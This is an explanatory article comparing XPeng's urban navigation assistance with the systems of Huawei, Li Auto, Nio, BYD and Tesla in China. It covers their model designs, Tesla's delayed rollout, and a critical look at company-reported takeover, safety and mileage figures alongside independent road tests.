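# XPeng in China's urban driver-assistance race with Huawei, Li Auto, Nio and Tesla

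## The competing systems and Tesla's entry into China

XPeng is an electric carmaker based in Guangzhou, China. Its cars can follow a navigation route through city traffic, steering, braking and accelerating while the driver supervises. Chinese carmakers usually call this urban NOA (navigation on autopilot). Huawei, Li Auto, Nio, Momenta and BYD offer or supply comparable systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software inspired many of these systems, and Tesla spent years trying to bring FSD to China.

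Recode China AI's *Meet Tesla FSD's Fiercest Competitors in China*, a newsletter article from December 2025, attributes the race to China's mature supply chain. Building an electric car there is no longer difficult, so carmakers cut prices and add features, and driver assistance is one of the few areas where they can still distinguish themselves.

All the city systems compared here are Level 2, or "combined driver assistance" in China's national standard, GB/T 40429-2021. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Some systems are marketed in China as "Level 2.99", but their drivers have the same legal responsibility as any other Level 2 driver.

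### One trip through Shanghai

Suppose a driver in Lujiazui, Shanghai's financial district, enters a destination and switches the system on, and the route soon requires a lane change. The software estimates the position and speed of the cars alongside, selects a gap, signals and steers across. *2025年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告* (黄, 2025), a road-test report from the broker Soochow Securities, rates a lane change at normal speed as simple to medium in difficulty. It classes pushing in between two slow-moving cars as a separate, hard manoeuvre.

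The next maneuver is an unprotected left turn, which has no traffic signal of its own. The software has to find a gap in oncoming traffic and allow for pedestrians and scooters crossing the road the car is about to enter.

Then the car reaches the Pearl roundabout, which was on the Soochow test route. It enters from Century Avenue, goes three quarters of the way round and leaves for Lujiazui Ring Road. It must give way on entry, keep its lane in the curve and move outwards in time for its exit.

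A takeover occurs when the driver brakes or turns the wheel to take back control. It may prevent a collision, but drivers also take over because the car is too slow or has stopped making progress, so two drivers in the same car can produce different counts. One of XPeng's takeovers in the Soochow test came at a tunnel exit, where the route required the car to cross three lanes.

The driver is responsible for an accident at every stage of this trip, even when the system is steering. Caixin's *Tesla Offers Free Trial of ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2025) reported that Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert when it offered a free trial of FSD in China. Level 3 systems would let drivers turn their attention elsewhere under set conditions, but Chinese regulators had not approved them when Recode China AI published its survey.

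### Who builds what

XPeng, Li Auto, Nio and Tesla develop their own driving software for their own cars. Huawei and Momenta supply other carmakers.

Huawei sells a nearly complete package of sensors, onboard chips, software and vehicle control under the names ADS and Qiankun. Its sensors include lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Through its Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, Huawei also takes part in nearly every stage of developing its partners' cars except manufacturing. Momenta, which the computer-vision scientist Cao Xudong founded about a decade ago, adapts its software to the customer's hardware. The software can run on Nvidia's Orin chips or Qualcomm's less powerful Snapdragon Ride, and the Pro version can work without lidar. Recode China AI lists BMW, Toyota, Mercedes-Benz and BYD among Momenta's customers.

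BYD belongs to both groups. It develops driver assistance under its own God's Eye brand, yet the God's Eye B car in the September 2025 Soochow test, a Denza Z9, ran Momenta's software. That car navigated city streets, so tier B had the function by then. The brand name alone does not show whether other tiers have it, because BYD sells God's Eye with different hardware and abilities. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, describes BYD expanding urban navigation across a range of models but gives no breakdown by tier.

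The companies also differ in the kind of neural network they use. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a driving path, replacing separate programs for recognising objects and planning a route around them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also does this, but builds on models of images and language. Li Auto's VLA combines camera and lidar data, the car's position and the navigation route into a three-dimensional description of the scene. A language model processes that description and any spoken instruction, and a final module generates the path. Nio uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop.

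Sources disagree about the design of Huawei's ADS. Recode China AI describes it as a mixture of hand-written rules, high-definition maps and neural networks, with a reported 20 million lines of code in version 4.0. According to the version history in 黄, which draws partly on Huawei's website, ADS stopped depending on high-definition maps with version 2.0 in 2023. The same history describes version 4.0 as end-to-end, with a driving model in the car and a simulator in the cloud that trains it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The two accounts can both be right about the use of rules, since Recode China AI expresses doubt that any purely end-to-end system is on sale in China, but they are harder to reconcile on maps.

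The table dates each version because the entries are not all from the same time. The entries for Huawei, Li Auto, Nio and BYD come from the Soochow test of September 2025. Huang expected frequent releases over the following six months, so newer software has probably replaced these versions. TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, measures a chip's rated peak performance.

| System | Sensors | Chip | Type of model | Version |
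|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng, Turing cars (P7) | Cameras, no lidar | Three XPeng Turing chips, 2,250 TOPS | Second-generation VLA | XOS 6.3.0, September 2026 |
| XPeng, older cars | Seven cameras feed the model | Two Nvidia Orin-X, 508 TOPS | Small distilled VLA | VLA 2.0 Lite, due December 2026 |
| Huawei ADS (Maextro S800) | Cameras, radar, four lidars | Huawei MDC | End-to-end, with world model | ADS 4.0.0, September 2025 |
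| Li Auto (i8) | Cameras, lidar | Nvidia Thor-U, 700 TOPS | VLA | OTA 8.0.1, September 2025 |
| Nio (ES8) | Cameras, lidar | Nio NX9031, 1,000 TOPS | World model | Cedar 1.3.0b3, September 2025 |
| BYD God's Eye B (Denza Z9) | Cameras, lidar | Nvidia Orin-X, 254 TOPS | Momenta end-to-end | 34.1.13, September 2025 |
| Tesla | Cameras, no lidar | Two-chip HW4 (AI4), 720 TOPS | End-to-end | 2026.26.300.12 and 2026.14.300.5, December 2026 |

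### XPeng's design

XPeng's earlier P5 carried lidar, while newer models such as the low-priced Mona rely on cameras and millimetre-wave radar. Without lidar, the car loses a direct measurement of distance, which the network has to infer from images. Most Chinese carmakers have kept lidar as a safeguard for poor visibility. XPeng's earlier software combined still pictures from the cameras. To compensate for the lack of lidar, the P7 combines video streams, which also carry information about movement.

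This takes a lot of computing, and XPeng designed its own chip, called Turing, partly to reduce its dependence on suppliers like Nvidia. The P7 in the Soochow test had three Turing chips, with a combined rated capacity about nine times that of one Orin-X, though rated peaks are a crude comparison between different chips. At the time of the test, XPeng was gradually releasing its first VLA to the car.

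The second generation followed in March 2026. Its image encoder, the part that turns camera pictures into numbers for the rest of the model, comes from a line of work that XPeng's foundation-model team describes in *TuringViT* (2026). The encoder cuts an image into small patches. In an ordinary transformer, the usual architecture for such encoders, the network compares every patch with every other, so the cost grows with the square of their number, N. TuringViT mostly uses a cheaper operation:

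G(X) ⊙ φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀφ(V)) / (N√d)

Q, K and V are three sets of values that the network computes from the patches, φ is a simple function, d is a fixed size and G(X) is a gate that helps to preserve fine detail. The network first combines K and V into a small matrix whose size does not depend on N, then multiplies by Q, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to N. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples N, which requires four times as much computation with this method and sixteen times as much with full comparison. Because this method never compares two patches directly, one layer in six still makes the full comparison.

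On 22 September 2026 XPeng released XOS 6.3.0, which gave the model a longer memory. *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (Aya, 2026) reports that, according to XPeng, the software retains 30 seconds of road data and a world model predicts the movements of nearby road users up to six seconds ahead. In principle, the software could continue to account for a cyclist who disappears behind a bus. XPeng also said that the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the onboard model had grown 3.5 times.

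XPeng's researchers have also worked on reasoning. A language model can write out its reasons before acting, but sentences take too long to generate in a moving car. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces them with a few short codes that connect directly to the driving path. In lane changes, the sideways error at the end of the predicted path fell from 1.616 to 0.648. This research result comes from test data and does not establish that cars on sale use the method.

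#### Fitting the model onto older chips

Many XPeng cars have less computing power than the P7. The company released a Lite version for one group of them, the Turing Max cars, alongside XOS 6.3.0 in September, but older cars with two Orin-X chips had to wait. A conventional vision-language model has billions of parameters and needs several seconds for one pass on an Orin-X, according to Sia (2026) in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 14 metres in each of those seconds.

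XPeng's foundation-model team describes its solution, TuringPAI, in *TuringPAI* (2026). The method begins with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output scores of a larger "teacher" model with a TuringViT encoder. The student has about 0.65 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion belong to an existing language model, Qwen2.5. It also trains on questions about depth and the position of objects. A caption may identify a car ahead but omit its distance and whether the gap is closing, both of which a camera-only system needs.

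The student also receives far less visual data because the images are compressed twice. First, filters condense each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token, which produces a quarter as many tokens as the 16-by-16 squares of a common design. Then a set of "latent queries", about 0.3 for every token in one frame, gathers information from the current frame and up to three earlier ones. Only the queries go to the language model.

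For a picture of 1,280 by 768 pixels, the common design yields 3,840 tokens, or 15,360 for four frames. TuringPAI yields 960 per frame and passes a total of about 288 to the language model for all four. The loss in accuracy seems small, since the driving model's path errors stayed within 1.2% of those of a version that kept all its tokens. But that version was also a compact model, so the figure does not measure how far an Orin-X car falls short of one with Turing chips.

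The remaining gain comes from XNRT, XPeng's own inference engine, which runs a trained model on the chip. It ran the same vision-language model 3.69 times as fast as Nvidia's TensorRT. Part of that speedup may come from XNRT using 16-bit numbers where the TensorRT run used 32-bit ones. In the car, one Orin-X produced twelve new driving paths a second, or one about every 1.2 metres at 50 km/h.

XPeng claims a much larger improvement in inference performance, "up to 40-fold". Sia attributes it to the model and the engine together, and gives no baseline. If the engine contributed 3.69 times, the smaller model and shorter input would have to contribute a further factor of about eleven. That is plausible if the baseline was a model with billions of parameters, but nobody can check it without knowing the baseline. The figure of twelve paths a second is more useful. At its AI Day on 25 November,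 XPeng scheduled the first release to cars with two Orin-X chips for December 2026 (Monika, 2026, *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*).

### Tesla's entry

Tesla announced a Chinese data centre in May 2021 and completed one in Shanghai that October, which many observers saw as preparation for FSD. From 2022, Chinese customers could buy the FSD package in advance, but it gave them only basic navigation functions.

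Tesla introduced city driving in China on 25 February 2025, a day after Fan (2025) reported for Bloomberg that it was coming, in *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China*. According to Global Times' *Tesla rolls out software updates for Chinese car owners* (2025), Tesla announced that the car could recognise traffic lights, go straight on, turn left or right, make U-turns, and change lanes according to its speed and route.

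Few owners received the update, which required the FSD package and a car with HW4, the computer that Tesla now calls AI4. Pandaily's *Tesla’s FSD Meets Challenges in Adapting to the Chinese Market* put the number of recipients below ten thousand. The software was also weaker than the American version. A source inside Tesla China told CarNewsChina (*No, Tesla didn’t start FSD rollout in China*, 2025) that Tesla had little Chinese training data and that the update could not handle local conditions such as bus lanes.

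On 17 March Tesla opened a free trial for HW4 cars that was due to run until 16 April, but paused it within days. KrASIA's *Tesla forced to suspend China FSD trial under stricter update rules* links the pause to a new requirement that carmakers get approval before sending out driver-assistance updates. On 24 March Tesla's customer support promised to release the feature once approval was complete, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025). Global China EV's *Tesla China reportedly paused Full Self-Driving (FSD) trial rollout* quotes a Tesla blogger who said Tesla had paused only the trial and had not withdrawn the feature, a claim that later evidence supports.

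Approval took far longer than Tesla forecast. 智通财经's *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, records most of the dates:

- In 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected approval by the end of that year.
- In November 2025 Musk described FSD as having "partial approval" in China and expected full approval in February or March 2026.
- In January 2026, at Davos, Musk hoped for February.
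- In April 2026 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, was aiming for the third quarter.
- On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders that approval would probably come that month.

In May 2026 Tesla added China to its list of markets for FSD (Supervised) and changed the product's Chinese name to Tesla Assisted Driving. Reuters attributes the new name to a request from regulators. *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China* (Ma, 2026) cites sources who said the listing referred to the lesser version already in Chinese cars, not the American version.

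The wider rollout began on the evening of 4 December 2026. 郑 (2026), in *特斯拉辅助驾驶功能在中国大陆正式推送*, gives the two software versions and confirms that the product remains Level 2. The functions listed on Tesla's Chinese website now include handling roundabouts, ramps and junctions with or without traffic lights, and reacting to pedestrians and cyclists. 林 (2026), in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, reports that owners received a notice for FSD V14, but Reuters could not immediately identify the version. Cars with the older HW3 computer cannot get the update, and drivers must take over at motorway toll stations.

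The legal status of Tesla's system is less clear than its launch suggests. 智通财经 attributes the phrase "partial approval" to an unnamed Chinese representative and cites no regulator's notice. Musk had used the same phrase a year earlier, so it does not by itself indicate a change. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) cautions that the rollout does not establish any broader approval. Tesla can evidently distribute this Level 2 product to the models on its list.

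#### What owners had before December 2026

Some Tesla owners in China had urban navigation before the December upgrade, although the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes the earlier product as limited to motorways. Reuters itself had reported a new city navigation feature in February 2025, as relayed by Rani (2025) in *Tesla launches autopilot software update in China*. In September 2025, six months after the trial stopped, testers for 黄 drove a Model 3 with FSD V13.2 around Shanghai. It made frequent mistakes with lanes and junctions but got through the roundabout without help on most runs. On 1 July 2026, Tesla's customer service confirmed that the function was open to some AI4 cars, as 钛媒体 reported in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3迎来FSD V14，中国车型是否同步升级？*.

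On 25 February 2025, Tesla began releasing city navigation in stages to owners with the package and an eligible HW4 car. The Reuters description is accurate for everyone else, who made up the great majority.

According to the July answer, the current Model Y was still excluded. The ten eligible variants listed in 刘 (2026), *FSD来了！特斯拉中国辅助驾驶套件开放*, include the long-range, all-wheel-drive version of the redesigned Model Y, if Tesla built it after February 2025. In December, owners of that car gained city navigation for the first time, while owners who already had the feature got newer software.

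## What the companies report about their own systems

### City coverage

At first the companies competed over how many cities their systems covered. XPeng began with selected owners in Guangzhou in September 2022, and Huawei's system opened in Shenzhen the same month. Li Auto began testing in Beijing and Shanghai in June 2023 and claimed about 100 cities that December. XPeng, which then called its navigation assistance XNGP, added 27 cities at once, including Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng expands nationwide coverage of XNGP for China market*. That brought its total to 52 around the start of 2024, and within about three months XPeng claimed 243.

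Huawei claimed nationwide coverage in early 2024, followed by Nio at the end of April, when it listed 726 cities, and Li Auto and XPeng in July. The gap between Nio's 726 cities and XPeng's 243 is partly due to differences in what each company counts as a city. China has only about 300 prefecture-level cities, so Nio must have included smaller places.

A company could count a city as open while its system worked on only some of the roads. Early versions relied on high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres. Someone had to survey each road and keep the map current, and companies usually started with the main roads. An owner in an open city might be able to use the system on the ring road but not for the last two kilometres home. A company could also announce a city when only a group of testers had the software, or wait until every owner of a suitable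 car had it.

Software that detects lanes with its own sensors can in principle drive on unmapped roads. Once the companies stopped depending on high-definition maps, they could enable their systems across the whole country at once, so the number of cities covered no longer distinguished them. Nationwide coverage also doesn't indicate how often the driver has to step in. Lew (2024), in *China EV makers bet on self-driving models to fend off Tesla*, reported that publicity had moved beyond coverage by the Guangzhou motor show of November 2024. Geely's Zeekr brand was still promising nationwide city navigation by the end of the year, but Xiaomi's chairman, Lei Jun, was already demonstrating a drive from one parking space to another, a function that only selected owners and journalists would be able to try at first.

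### Takeovers and accidents

A takeover rate describes the driver's experience better than a city count does, provided the company states the roads, the software version and the kinds of takeover it counted. At its AI Day on 25 November 2026, XPeng reported that takeovers per 100 km on small roads had fallen by 28% since September, when the Lite version of its second-generation VLA began to reach Max cars with a single Turing chip. The figure comes from a press release carried by 运营商财经网, *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026).

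The release gives no starting rate, so the 28% fall doesn't show how often drivers still take over. If they had been taking over 10 times per 100 km, they now do so 7.2 times, or about once every 14 km. Someone who drives 20 km a day on such roads would still take over once or twice a day. If they had been taking over once per 100 km, the rate is now 0.72, or about once every 139 km, and the same driver would take over about once a week.

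XPeng also doesn't define "small roads" or separate takeovers for safety from those by impatient drivers. Over the same period, the share of city distance that owners drove with the system on rose by 30%, and the average city distance each car covered with it on rose by 25%. Owners who trust the system more may interrupt it less, even if the software drives no better. They may also start using it on harder streets, which would raise the takeover rate. The 28% therefore reflects changes in both the software and how owners use it, and I can't see a way to separate the two using the published figures.

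XPeng's other safety figures have similar gaps. *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级* (闫, 2026) relays a claim from the August launch of XOS 6.3.0 that "comprehensive" safety had improved 20-fold. Because the claim has no unit, readers can't tell whether it means a fall in accidents, which would be remarkable, or in failures on a simulator test, which might be routine. In November XPeng said that the accident-claim rate of its brand's cars had fallen 13.93% since the second-generation VLA came out. That figure at least concerns real accidents, but it covers the whole brand, including cars with two Orin-X chips that had not yet received the new model. Aya also reports a claim by XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, that real-world tests put the Lite version in the top tier of Chinese Level 2 systems. A 28% improvement on XPeng's own earlier result does not show how it ranks against other companies.

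Huawei prefers to compare its system with human drivers. On 26 November 2026 Jin Yuzhi, who heads the Qiankun product line, said that cars with ADS switched on had a "safe driving distance" 6.02 times the average for ordinary drivers in China, according to 快科技's *靳玉志：华为乾崑智驾ADS累计行驶里程超183亿公里* (2026). "Safe driving distance" presumably means the distance between accidents. When people drove the same cars manually, with ADS providing only its active safety functions, the distance was 3.21 times the average.

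Dividing one number by the other gives 1.9, the advantage of assisted over manual driving in Huawei-equipped cars. The rest of the sixfold gap is present even when people drive these cars manually, and may come from emergency braking, the age of the cars or the habits of their owners. The 1.9 is also hard to interpret, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they do so mostly on motorways, where accidents per kilometre are rarer, the ratio would exceed one even if the software made driving no safer. Supervising drivers also prevent some accidents by taking over. IT之家's *华为乾崑智驾累计辅助驾驶里程突破180亿公里* (2026) reports that Huawei's average for human drivers is an estimate.

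Huawei also says its cars have actively avoided 7.18 million "possible collisions". Those cars have travelled 50.87 billion km in total, so this is about one every 7,100 km. Ordinary drivers crash far less often than that, so most of these events would probably have ended harmlessly anyway.

### XPeng's video against Tesla

On 14 May 2026, XPeng's official X account posted a video comparing a P7 running VLA 2.0 with a Tesla Model 3 running FSD. *XPENG Declares VLA 2.0 Superior To Tesla's FSD In Dramatic Real-World Test* (Ashraf, 2026) describes the drivers as two American Tesla enthusiasts, the car vlogger Rich Rebuilds and a collaborator named Joe, who travelled to China for the test. Both cars drove the same routes through dense city traffic, with scooters, pedestrian crossings and parked vehicles. The P7 needed two takeovers and the Model 3 seven. In the footage, the Tesla hesitates, attempts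 wrong turns and needs help at congested junctions.

Ashraf's account does not give the length of the routes, so the takeover counts cannot be converted to a rate per 100 km. The counts are also small. If the two systems were equally good and each of the nine takeovers was equally likely to happen in either car, a split of seven to two or more lopsided would still occur about 18% of the time. XPeng published the result and had an obvious interest in it. It probably would not have released the video if the Tesla had been the car with two takeovers.

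The choice of competitor matters more than the arithmetic. Critics on X pointed out that Tesla's software in China was a restricted or older version of the American product. The video may well show that the P7 was better than the Tesla a Chinese customer could buy that month, but it is not evidence of how the P7 compares with FSD V14 in California, the benchmark XPeng had chosen.

### The August 2026 goal

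After trying Tesla's FSD V14.2 in Silicon Valley in December 2025, He Xiaopeng made a bet with XPeng's driving team. According to LongPort's *XPeng and Li Auto fiercely debate VLA*, XPeng's VLA had until 30 August 2026 to achieve "the overall effect" that V14.2 had in Silicon Valley. Teslarati specifies that XPeng had to match this performance on Chinese roads. He Xiaopeng would build a Chinese-style canteen in Silicon Valley if the team succeeded, and Liu Xianming, who leads the driving work, would have to run naked across the Golden Gate Bridge if it failed.

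The wording changed in April, when He Xiaopeng described the goal at the Beijing motor show as "to fully outperform Tesla's FSD in the Chinese market", according to Ian (2026) in *XPeng CEO reiterates goal to surpass Tesla's self-driving in China by August*. Taken literally, that is an easier test, because the FSD in Chinese cars was the weaker product, although Ian still gives V14.2 in Silicon Valley as the benchmark. He Xiaopeng also said that XPeng was already ahead in some complex situations. But 新浪新闻's *何小鹏重申全面超越特斯拉FSD* (2026) noted that nobody could compare the two systems directly, because China had not approved Tesla's full system.

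XPeng launched XOS 6.3.0 on 27 August, three days before the deadline. *时间开始了* (电动汽车观察家, 2026) gives an enthusiastic, detailed account but no measured comparison with V14.2. XPeng compared the new model's size and response speed with those of its own earlier software. It also showed videos of test cars waiting for a vehicle ahead to finish a three-point turn, reacting to a tyre thrown into the road, and driving on and off a ferry. The videos are impressive, but XPeng could have filmed each scene repeatedly until the system succeeded. Most customers had to wait for the full rollout on 22 September, more than three weeks after the deadline.

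XPeng followed with another comparison, this time with V14, on 28 September. The blogger 安静文艺范儿 (2026), in *小鹏VLA2.0海外竞技特斯拉FSD v14，小鹏胜出*, writes that it took place abroad and declares XPeng the winner, but gives no route or takeover count. Another blogger, 人间百味集 (2026), in *小鹏 6.3.0 量产版通过无保护路口*, thought one of the comparison's scenes, a junction with pedestrians crossing, was too simple to prove much.

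XPeng has not shown that it met the goal. The bet was between the chairman and his own staff, and its criterion, "overall effect", has no unit or threshold. The result could have been checked if they had set a numerical target, such as equal takeovers per 100 km on matched routes in Guangzhou and Palo Alto.

### Distance driven

Huawei prefers to cite cumulative distance. By 26 November 2026, drivers had covered 18.34 billion km with ADS switched on, in 62 models from 26 brands. That is about three quarters of Tesla's worldwide FSD total of roughly 24 billion km.

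In July Huawei had to defend its mileage total after people noticed that the counter on its website kept rising when their devices were offline. Jin explained that the page animates the change between one data update and the next, and that an animation already under way continues for a while without a connection, according to 快科技's *华为高管：L4商用2028年实现 今年年底乾崑智驾里程将破200亿公里* (2026). This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't verify the total. Jin also forecast that the total would reach 20 billion km by the end of the year. It grew by about 42 million km a day between 8 August, when it stood at 13.7 billion, and 26 November. At that pace it would reach 19.8 billion on 31 December.

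A large total distance shows that many people use a system, but it says little about how safely they use it. Suppose one company's cars have 1,000 serious accidents in 10 billion km and another's have 4,000 in 20 billion. The second company has the larger total, but its accident rate is twice as high. 快科技's *全国第一！华为乾崑智驾里程突破137亿公里* (2026) reports that Huawei's total combines city streets, motorways, country roads and underground car parks. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the driving was in cities.

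Distance also does not translate directly into training data, because a thousand kilometres of quiet motorway contain mostly similar scenes, while a model learns more from a cyclist who turns back halfway across a junction. At the August launch, Liu said that data has two dimensions, scale and quality, and that XPeng needs variety as well as volume. When its model fails somewhere, XPeng searches its recordings for similar scenes and trains on those. It also generates scenes with a simulator. Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026) describes how the simulator rebuilds real streets from recorded drives and then varies the traffic, weather and light, so that engineers can produce rare situations without waiting for them to occur.

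Location limits how Tesla can use its 24 billion km of driving data. A broker's note from June, *特斯拉 FSD 入华驱动高阶智驾加速* (2026), argues that Tesla cannot carry over its global training data because Chinese data may not leave the country. That seems too strong to me, because an export ban keeps Chinese recordings out of Tesla's American data centres but does not by itself stop Tesla from bringing a trained model into China. XPeng claims in its publicity that its own model, trained on Chinese data, drove almost as well in Munich as at home with hardly any German data added. If that is right, Tesla's foreign data is more useful in China than the note suggests.

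### What rivals conceded about Tesla

In the same months as XPeng's video, engineers at the Chinese companies spoke about Tesla quite differently. Zhan, Li Auto's head of autonomous-driving research and development, spent two weeks in May 2026 testing the latest FSD in Silicon Valley, after colleagues in the industry kept coming back saying that Tesla was ahead. Li Auto acknowledged that lead and took FSD as its benchmark, according to EVMagz. *“赶超”特斯拉FSD？ 理想、小鹏立下“赌约”* (徐, 2026) reports that on 15 June the company set targets of releasing a new version of its Mach VLA in the third quarter and matching FSD V14 in the fourth. Gasgoo's *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?* adds a promise from the same event that safety and efficiency would "surpass humans", which is also a target rather than a result.

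XPeng was less direct in conceding that it trailed Tesla. Liu told the electric-car site Electrek that XPeng had matched FSD v13, was "almost v14", and could match v14 by the end of the summer, according to the forum post *Xpeng is Agressively Developing their FSD*. Liu also said XPeng was spending about 300 million yuan ($41 million) a month on AI training alone. Nio's chief executive, Li Bin, reportedly placed Tesla among the best in the industry, but the source, Basenor's *NIO CEO Praises Tesla FSD, Wants to Test the Next Version*, is an accessory seller's blog post that relies on a post on X.

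These admissions are compatible with the boasts because they concern different Teslas. In May 2025 XPeng's president, Brian Gu, said that Chinese systems had done better than FSD on Chinese streets, and acknowledged that local training data gave them a "home court advantage" (Confino (2025), *Chinese EV exec says China rollout of Tesla’s self-driving tech*). Gu was talking about the Tesla sold in China, while Zhan and Liu were talking about the one in California. Together, the managers' statements place XPeng roughly between the two in mid-2026, ahead of the Tesla in China and behind the one in California.

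### Advertising rules and the safety standard

Chinese regulators began to restrict this kind of publicity in April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance. At a meeting on 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told about 60 car industry representatives not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and to replace terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" with "combined driver assistance". It also told them to stop using customers to test unfinished software, a practice that had helped some companies announce new cities early.

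The rules have changed what companies call their systems more than the figures they publish. Tesla's product in China became "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in 2025, about a year before it took its present name. XPeng still published comparisons with Tesla in May and September 2026. A ban on exaggeration is hard to apply to a percentage without a baseline, because the percentage can be accurate.

Regulators approved a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955—2026, on 27 June 2026. They plan to bring it into force on 1 January 2027, so in early December no carmaker yet had to comply. In April, when the near-final draft appeared, 每经网 warned in a headline that models that fall short will be barred from the market.

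新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) carries the ministry's explanation of the mandatory national standard. The standard sets separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation assistance, which covers all the city systems. Carmakers will have to record data, monitor the driver's state, and give users instructions and training. Inspectors will check documents and test the cars on a track and on public roads. The ministry says the standard is consistent in its core with UN R171, the United Nations regulation on such systems, but more detailed on driver monitoring and the conditions for passing each track test.

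This will assure buyers that a navigation system meets a common minimum. In its explanation, the ministry mentions no duty to publish takeover rates, and two systems that pass could still differ tenfold in how often their drivers take over.

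## What outside tests found

### Drives on public roads

AutoLab, a Chinese channel that broadcasts car tests live on Weibo, compared Tesla with local rivals within days of the February 2025 launch. Its testers drove a Model Y and one competitor at a time on the same roads. Bobylev (2025) reviewed the recordings in *Comparison of Tesla “FSD” in China with ADAS systems of Xpeng, Xiaomi*. In the longest, which ran for more than three hours, the driver of a Li Auto L9 took control 10 times and the Tesla driver 16 times. In other tests, a Smart #5 needed 5 takeovers to the Tesla's 9, and a Xiaomi SU7 needed none to the Tesla's 6, though the Xiaomi and the Tesla followed slightly different routes.

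The XPeng comparison was much shorter. A P7+ and the Model Y each attempted four manoeuvres around roundabouts with traffic lights, and both completed three of them. The fourth required a move to the left soon after leaving the roundabout. The XPeng changed lanes quickly, but the Tesla tried to do so late, when another car was in the way, and needed its driver's help.

One failure in four attempts is weak evidence by itself, but the Tesla had the same trouble twice on the drive against the Xiaomi, where it also tried to enter a bicycle lane. The Tesla had 31 takeovers in the three longer pairings, compared with 15 for its rivals combined. At least one of the 31 happened because the driver wanted to change the route, not because of a software fault.

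#### The Shanghai route

The broker Soochow Securities tested cars repeatedly on one route, which makes its test more informative than any single drive. On 17 and 18 September 2025, nearly 50 people rode in ten cars around a 7 km loop in Lujiazui that included the Pearl roundabout and a U-turn. They rated each car from 0 (unusable) to 5 (better than expected). According to 黄, drivers generally took over only when the system could not do what the route required or when danger was imminent, so few of the recorded takeovers should be due to impatience.

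The table gives the results for the companies compared here. The last column comes from a separate set of longer drives, one per car.

| Car and system | Mean takeovers per 7 km loop | Km per takeover | Overall rating | Takeovers on the long drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maextro S800, Huawei | 0.60 | 11.7 | 4.58 | 5 |
| Li Auto i8 | 1.47 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| XPeng P7 | 1.51 | 4.6 | 3.66 | 2 |
| Nio ES8 | 2.03 | 3.4 | 3.79 | 5 |
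| Denza Z9, Momenta | 2.54 | 2.8 | 2.82 | 4 |
| Audi A5L Sportback, Huawei | 3.75 | 1.9 | 2.12 | 7 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5.73 | 1.2 | 2.05 | No drive |

Huawei's name on a car is a poor guide to how it will drive, because Huawei supplied the systems in both the best car in the table and the second worst, a petrol-engined Audi. The Audi could rarely get round the roundabout. It also has no screen showing what the system detects, which Soochow suggests may have lowered people's trust in it.

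The distances in the third column are much shorter than an owner should expect in daily use, because Soochow's 7 km loop includes two hard manoeuvres, a roundabout and a U-turn. A system that fails at one roundabout in four and one U-turn in four, and elsewhere needs a takeover every 20 km, would average 0.85 takeovers on this loop, or one every 8 km. On a commute with no roundabout or U-turn, it would go 20 km between takeovers. The order of the cars could change too, since the Audi would gain more than most from a route without roundabouts.

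XPeng and Li Auto were effectively level, differing by one takeover in 25 loops. Huawei's lead over XPeng is harder to attribute to chance. Soochow does not state how many loops each car drove, but if it was 20, Huawei's car would have had 12 takeovers and XPeng's 30. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. Different drivers could also explain the gap, because Soochow could not keep the same driver for every car, and a nervous driver brakes sooner than a relaxed one.

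The longer drives removed that problem because the same driver and assessor, both from Soochow's car team, rode in every car. Most drives lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and they added a tunnel and a narrow single-lane street with bicycles and scooters along its sides. XPeng did better than Huawei on these drives, with 2 takeovers to Huawei's 5.

But the two drives differed. XPeng's took place on 1 September, about two weeks before the others, and skipped a stop with roadworks that Huawei's and Li Auto's included. Li Auto's driver took over at roadworks, among other places. However, XPeng's car drove in heavy evening traffic, while Huawei's set off after 9:30 pm in moderate traffic.

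Even under identical conditions, seven takeovers would be too few to show a difference between the two companies. If their true takeover rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time.

The reasons for the takeovers are more useful than the totals. Huawei's car drove aggressively, and its driver intervened mostly for safety. Li Auto's driver intervened mostly to save time. Apart from the tunnel exit, XPeng's driver took over only once, during a three-point turn on a narrow road. Nio's driver took over mostly when the car had to push into a queue, and once because of the kerb at a T-junction where illegally parked cars left little room.

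Soochow had done similar test drives in January 2025, and the weaker systems had improved most since then. Takeovers fell from 13 to 4 for Denza, from 11 to 4 for Li Auto and from 21 to 5 for Xiaomi. XPeng, which started from 4, had less room to improve. Huawei went from 4 to 5, which Soochow treats as no change.

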